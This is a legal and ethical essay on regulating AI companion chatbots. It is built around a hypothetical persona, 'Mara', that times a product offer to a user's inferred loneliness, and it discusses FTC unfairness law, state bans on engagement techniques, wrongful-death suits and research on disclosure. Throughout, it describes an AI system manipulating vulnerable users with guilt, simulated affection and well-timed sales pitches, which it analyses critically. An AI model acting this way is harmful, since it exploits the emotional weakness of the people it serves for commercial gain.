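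The hardest element to prove is that subscribers could not reasonably avoid the injury. The man knew that Mara was artificial and that the message was an advertisement, and he could have refused the offer. Disclosure therefore helps the company more here than it does under EU consumer law. The FTC could reply that people cannot guard against timing they do not know about. It could also cite its policy statement, which treats undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as selling fraudulent cures to people with cancer, as an unfair sales technique. That example is much more extreme than selling a working face cream to a lonely man.

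The company might argue that people benefit from a companion that remembers them. That would be a good defence of the chat as a whole but a weaker defence of timing offers for when users feel lonely, because the company could stop timing offers this way and keep the rest of the chat.

The FTC seems unlikely to test this argument soon. Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex in June 2026 that he would apply the agency's existing powers over deception, unfairness and false advertising to chatbots rather than develop new legal doctrines for AI. Most of the agency's AI cases under his leadership have concerned deceptive claims, such as DoNotPay's claim to offer the "world's first robot lawyer". An unfairness case over a companion's emotional messages would go well beyond those cases.

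### State bans on engagement techniques

Some US states have avoided these difficulties by banning particular techniques. A regulator then has to prove that the companion used a banned technique, but not that the technique significantly harmed anyone.

Washington's HB 2225, effective January 1, 2027, has the most detailed list of manipulative engagement techniques. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent AI companions from using these techniques on minors. They include excessive praise meant to create attachment, reminders to come back for emotional support, simulated loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, and requests for purchases that the companion presents as necessary to maintain the relationship. Oregon's 2026 law restricts similar techniques for minors, including rewards at unpredictable intervals.

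If the subscriber were a 15-year-old in Seattle, "I'll miss you" in reply to a goodnight would probably count as simulated loneliness. The offer itself might not be a violation, because Mara suggested the bundle as a way for him to look after himself. The hardest part of the purchase rule to prove would be that she presented it as something he had to buy to keep her company. As with Washington's hourly notices for minors, a regulator would also have to show that the company knew his age or aimed Mara at minors.

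California's SB 1119 also targets claims of emotion in children's chats from July 2027. "I'll miss you" comes close to such a claim, though the company could call it a figure of speech.

None of these bans would protect the adult subscriber, or adults like Wongbandue, whose stroke had made him easier to mislead. An early version of California's SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards for users of any age, but the legislature removed that provision before passing the bill. One argument for the age limit is that adults should be free to choose an affectionate companion, even one that pretends to miss them. MLex reported in June 2026 that more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, many of them to prevent encouragement of self-harm or sexual content.

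### Lawsuits over companion design

Private lawsuits have so far put more pressure on AI companion companies in the United States than regulators have. MLex counted at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies by June 2026.

The most important ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with characters on Character.AI. The companies asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, partly because the First Amendment protects speech. Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims about defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI's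 chats already had a notice that everything the characters wrote was made up.

The judge did not decide whether the design was defective or had caused the death. The ruling does not bind other courts, but later plaintiffs can use its reasoning. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, so none of them will go to a jury. By then, Character.AI had stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters.

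State attorneys general have also sued chatbot companies. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots endangered children. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general announced a wide-ranging civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. These cases could produce rulings on chatbot design even if the families' lawsuits keep ending in settlements.

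Mara's subscriber could not easily use product liability law to recover his $120, because it generally covers injuries to people and damage to property, not unwanted purchases. If he had become dependent on Mara and suffered a breakdown, causation would probably be the hardest element to prove. His lawyers would have to separate the effect of the company's design from the effect of the loneliness that brought him to the chat.

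## Arguments for and against relying on disclosure

Most rules on synthetic personas require disclosure and then let adults decide for themselves. The Munich subscriber who paid €120 for Mara's creams knew that she was artificial, that the offer was advertising and which company ran her. One can argue that he therefore has no grounds for complaint, or that the company took advantage of him anyway.

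### The case for stopping at disclosure

An adult who knows what Mara is may reasonably prefer her company to an evening alone. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict adults' freedom only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. On this view, the subscriber is entitled to an affectionate companion even if he becomes dependent on it. The argument is strong for his decision to subscribe but weaker for the purchase, because he did not know that the system had inferred his loneliness and used it to time the offer.

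People also have strong feelings about characters they know are invented. In 1975, the philosopher Colin Radford asked how readers can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina when they know she never existed, and concluded that such feelings are inconsistent. Kendall Walton later suggested that readers are playing a game of make-believe, in which they pity her without believing she exists. A subscriber who wishes Mara good night may be doing much the same. Novelists and filmmakers earn money from these feelings, and few people think a novel needs any warning beyond being labelled as a novel.

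But *Anna Karenina* is the same for every reader, and Tolstoy could not rewrite a chapter for someone whose partner had just left. Mara can respond to a subscriber's situation and try to sell him something when he is most upset. The comparison with fiction also weakens the case for labels, because if the subscriber's feelings never depended on believing that Mara was human, telling him that she is not will not change them.

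Defenders of disclosure can also point out that salespeople have always adapted to their customers. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, accepts that a good salesperson notices a customer's watch and way of speaking, and that an aggressive one may exploit a weakness. But he considers the "systemization of the personal" new, because it combines this individual attention with large-scale automation. A salesperson cannot redesign the shop for each customer and usually knows only what the customer reveals during a visit. Mara's system has eight months of messages and can test its wording on thousands of other subscribers. But experiments have so far found small or inconsistent gains from personal data, so this difference may matter less in practice than Calo expected.

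A label restricts speech less than a ban does. A company that has to add the word "advertisement" can still make its offer, whereas a ban on offers timed to loneliness would block even a truthful offer at that moment. Calo suggests that the government could instead limit what data companies collect, much as trespass law limits what reporters may do without censoring their articles. Such limits might still conflict with the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for drug marketing. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, sympathised with Calo's proposals but feared that some of their restraints on speech would violate the First Amendment. He also thought that regulators could already act against some of the worst abuses.

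Regulators may also struggle to distinguish manipulation from good service. A website that enlarges its text for someone with poor eyesight is adapting to a weakness, but regulators should not punish it. Calo proposes that regulators intervene only when a company's interests clearly conflict with the customer's, as when a seller charges a woman more for flowers because she has just had a fight with her spouse. He points out that courts already make similar judgements when they decide whether influence is "undue" or a contract term "unconscionable".

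Mara's offer is a harder case than the flowers, because the company that owns her charges its usual price and the man may be glad to have the creams. But their interests conflict over timing. He would be better off considering the offer when his judgement is good, while the company wants him to see it when he is most likely to accept.

### Influence that does not depend on a false belief

Mara can influence people through guilt, affection or habit even if they know she is artificial. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how the person decides, and can do so more effectively when they tailor their methods to that person.

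On this account, manipulation differs from persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and from coercion, which leaves someone only one acceptable option. Manipulation can work through a true remark at the right moment as well as through a lie. Someone whom others secretly steer towards a good decision has still been manipulated, because he could not take their influence into account and so lost some control over the decision.

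If manipulation has to be hidden, disclosure should be a good remedy, because a person who knows about an influence can resist it or decide to go along with it. It is hard to establish how much the person has to know. The Munich subscriber knew about the advertising but not the reason for its timing, so the part of the influence that mattered was hidden even though every label was accurate.

A general notice about personalisation at sign-up would not have changed this. To reveal the influence fully, the company would have to explain the offer when it appeared: "We are showing you this now because our system thinks you are lonely."

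The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that manipulation can be defined by its being hidden, because it is unclear how much has to be revealed. A government that puts shocking pictures on cigarette packets, for example, does not explain the psychology behind them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there, whereas hidden influence defeats people's ordinary assumptions. Oddly, this reply implies that if everyone came to expect that an AI companion's "I'll miss you" was a sales technique, the message would become less manipulative without the company changing anything.

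Even with a full explanation next to the offer, the man might buy the creams to avoid disappointing Mara. On the hidden-influence account, the company would then have tempted or pressured him, but not manipulated him. Other philosophers disagree because a blatant guilt trip seems manipulative to them. One competing account defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator uses whatever works without caring whether it gives the other person a good reason to act.

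Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require that someone intend the influence to be hidden, so their account fits poorly when a model learns to exploit lonely users without anyone having planned it. The careless-influence account fits better, because a company that trains a system only to increase sales rewards the system for every purchase, whatever the user's reason for buying. Better disclosure would not solve that problem, and the company would have to change what it trains the system to do.

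Calo is more concerned with people's ability to act in their own interest, which varies with the situation. He describes a marketing study that claimed women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and recommended these "prime vulnerability moments" for selling beauty products. A woman who learned of this strategy might be annoyed enough to resist it, but if she was exhausted or upset, knowing why the advertisement had appeared would not change how she felt.

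### The general critique of mandated disclosure

Legislators have relied on disclosure for decades, in areas from mortgages to dog breeding. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred statutes requiring it in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. Their review of the research concluded that such laws regularly fail. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

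The argument against relying on disclosure is that too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose useful facts, companies must present them properly, and people must read, understand and use them. If 20% of the remaining subscribers failed at each of the five steps described earlier, from seeing a notice to acting on it, only about 33% would complete all five.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warn that disclosure can displace better regulation. A legislature that has required an "AI" label may think it has dealt with companions and leave their sales methods unregulated. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard notice that a law forces on everyone, but they do not deny that information can help people. They offer no general replacement for such notices. In a later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they told policymakers to work out which problems need regulation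 and what would help with each.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. The notice that Mara is AI may be one of them. Unlike the loan terms they criticise, it contains a single fact and requires no calculation, and someone who believes he is writing to a woman urgently needs that fact. Their critique applies better to a notice about how Mara's system adapts. A full account of what the system stores, what it infers and how it uses the results could easily become as long and unreadable as a loan agreement.

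### When disclosure makes advice worse

A notice that doesn't help people can still leave them worse off if it changes how the adviser behaves. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can change advisers' behavior. In a version of the experiment in Cain's dissertation, 147 students either estimated the value of coins in a jar or advised an estimator. Advisers could examine the jar closely. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The jars contained $18.16 on average.

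| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error | Estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate (disclosed) | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| A high estimate (not disclosed) | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| A high estimate (disclosed) | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

When estimators learned of the conflict of interest, their advisers exaggerated by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for this, so their errors grew. They also earned less, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

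Cain acknowledges a weakness in the experiment. Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was only two cents from the true average, even though individual guesses were further off. Cain therefore designed a second experiment with house prices, about which participants had better information.

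*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two possible reasons why advisers exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may feel that biased advice is fair once they have warned the other person, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate strategically because they expect the other person to discount what they say.

The employees who design Mara might feel freer to use aggressive sales techniques once her chat has a clear label, even though the software itself has no conscience. Strategic exaggeration could also arise without anyone choosing it. If a label made subscribers more sceptical and the company kept training the system on sales, training would favour replies that overcame their scepticism. Researchers have not yet tested either possibility with a commercial companion.

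Disclosure can also pressure the person receiving advice to follow it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry in which a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he also disclosed that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although they trusted him less. Passengers did not want to imply that he was biased or deprive him of his bonus.

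In related experiments with dice, 84% of participants followed bad advice when the adviser personally disclosed the conflict, but only 52% did when they learned of it from someone else. Letting people change their decision after the adviser had left reduced compliance from 88% to 50%. A subscriber who is fond of Mara might feel similar pressure if she told him herself that she earned money from his purchases. It would be safer for the app to disclose this outside the conversation and let him decide later. But the passengers were dealing with a real man, and people may feel less obliged to software.

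Other experiments have been more favourable to disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that Koch and Schmidt found disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect and people learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same when people could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In ordinary life, biased advisers often believe their own advice, and customers cannot prove otherwise. Mara's subscriber is in a similar position, since he will probably never find out whether another cream, or none, would have been better for him.

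*Nothing to declare* found that disclosure can also lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. This may be the best argument for requiring companies to reveal embarrassing practices. A company that had to write "we timed this offer to your loneliness" might stop the practice, which would protect even subscribers who never read notices.

Competition could have a similar effect. Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But a subscriber who leaves Mara for another companion loses eight months of shared history, so he is less free to switch than someone choosing between financial advisers.

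### Proposals between a label and a ban

Rules could require companies to disclose what a persona infers about a user and what the company has optimised it to achieve. The Munich subscriber would see next to the offer that the system had classified him as lonely and selects offers to increase sales. He could correct the classification or ignore the offer. This would reveal the influence while he was considering the offer, and in one experiment, quoting a political chatbot's instructions halved its influence.

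The main objection to relying on disclosure is that a lonely user would still have to protect himself when he is vulnerable. Disclosure could even increase his trust. Sah reports an experiment in which 74% of men chose surgery after a surgeon admitted to being biased towards it, compared with 65% when he did not, because the admission made him seem more expert. A notice such as "Our system noticed that you are lonely" might make an AI companion seem perceptive. Companies may also be unable to explain why a trained model wrote a particular reply, though they can say what they trained it for.

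A switch to turn adaptation off would give the subscriber more control, but it could not stop all adaptation because Mara would still have to respond to what he wrote. It would be more practical to let her remember his sister's name but stop the system from using his messages to choose or time offers. He could then keep what he values about the companion without the targeted selling.

A switch helps only those who use it, and most people keep the default setting, so the law would have to make "off" the default to protect many subscribers. Calo also cites research in which people revealed more about themselves when they seemed to have more control over their data, so the switch might encourage the man to confide even more. Calo's own proposal would make companies offer a paid version with stronger privacy protection. Companies would have a reason to accept this change, but people who could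 not afford the paid version would remain exposed.

Separating companionship from selling would remove the need for such choices. Mara could talk with the subscriber about his weekend but could not recommend products, and the company's shop could not use their conversations. She would answer his goodnight message on Friday with only a goodnight. There is a precedent in accounting, where regulators' interventions led firms to separate auditing from consulting, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency*.

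This would probably make the chat more expensive, since sales of creams could no longer subsidise it. A company that depended on subscriptions would still have a reason to keep him attached to Mara. Some users would also lose advice they wanted, because a person with severe acne may well ask a skincare company's persona about creams. A milder version would allow recommendations but require every purchase to be made outside the chat, perhaps not until the next day. Sah's finding that people often changed their minds once the adviser had left suggests that this could help, with little inconvenience to those who wanted the product.

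A duty of loyalty would be the strongest measure short of a ban. It would require the company to put the user's interests before its own when the two conflict. Calo compares the situation to that of estate agents who help people find a house but earn more when the buyer pays more. Some jurisdictions require these agents to deal fairly with buyers. Under a duty of loyalty, Mara could recommend a cream that suited the subscriber's skin, but the company could not use his loneliness to sell it to him. If he needed no cream, she would have to tell him so. A court would examine how the company had treated him, and he could not lose the case simply because he had seen a notice.

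The main objection is that nobody expects a shop to be loyal in this sense. Every seller wants customers to spend money, and a company could not easily predict which recommendations a court would consider disloyal. A cautious company might monitor subscribers more closely to decide whether they were in a fit state to buy, which would be intrusive and rather condescending. Legislators could avoid many of these problems with a narrower duty that only prohibited companies from using what people confide in a companion against their interests. Courts would still have to decide when a use was against someone's interests, but the Munich subscriber would no longer have to show that he had been deceived, pressured or seriously harmed.
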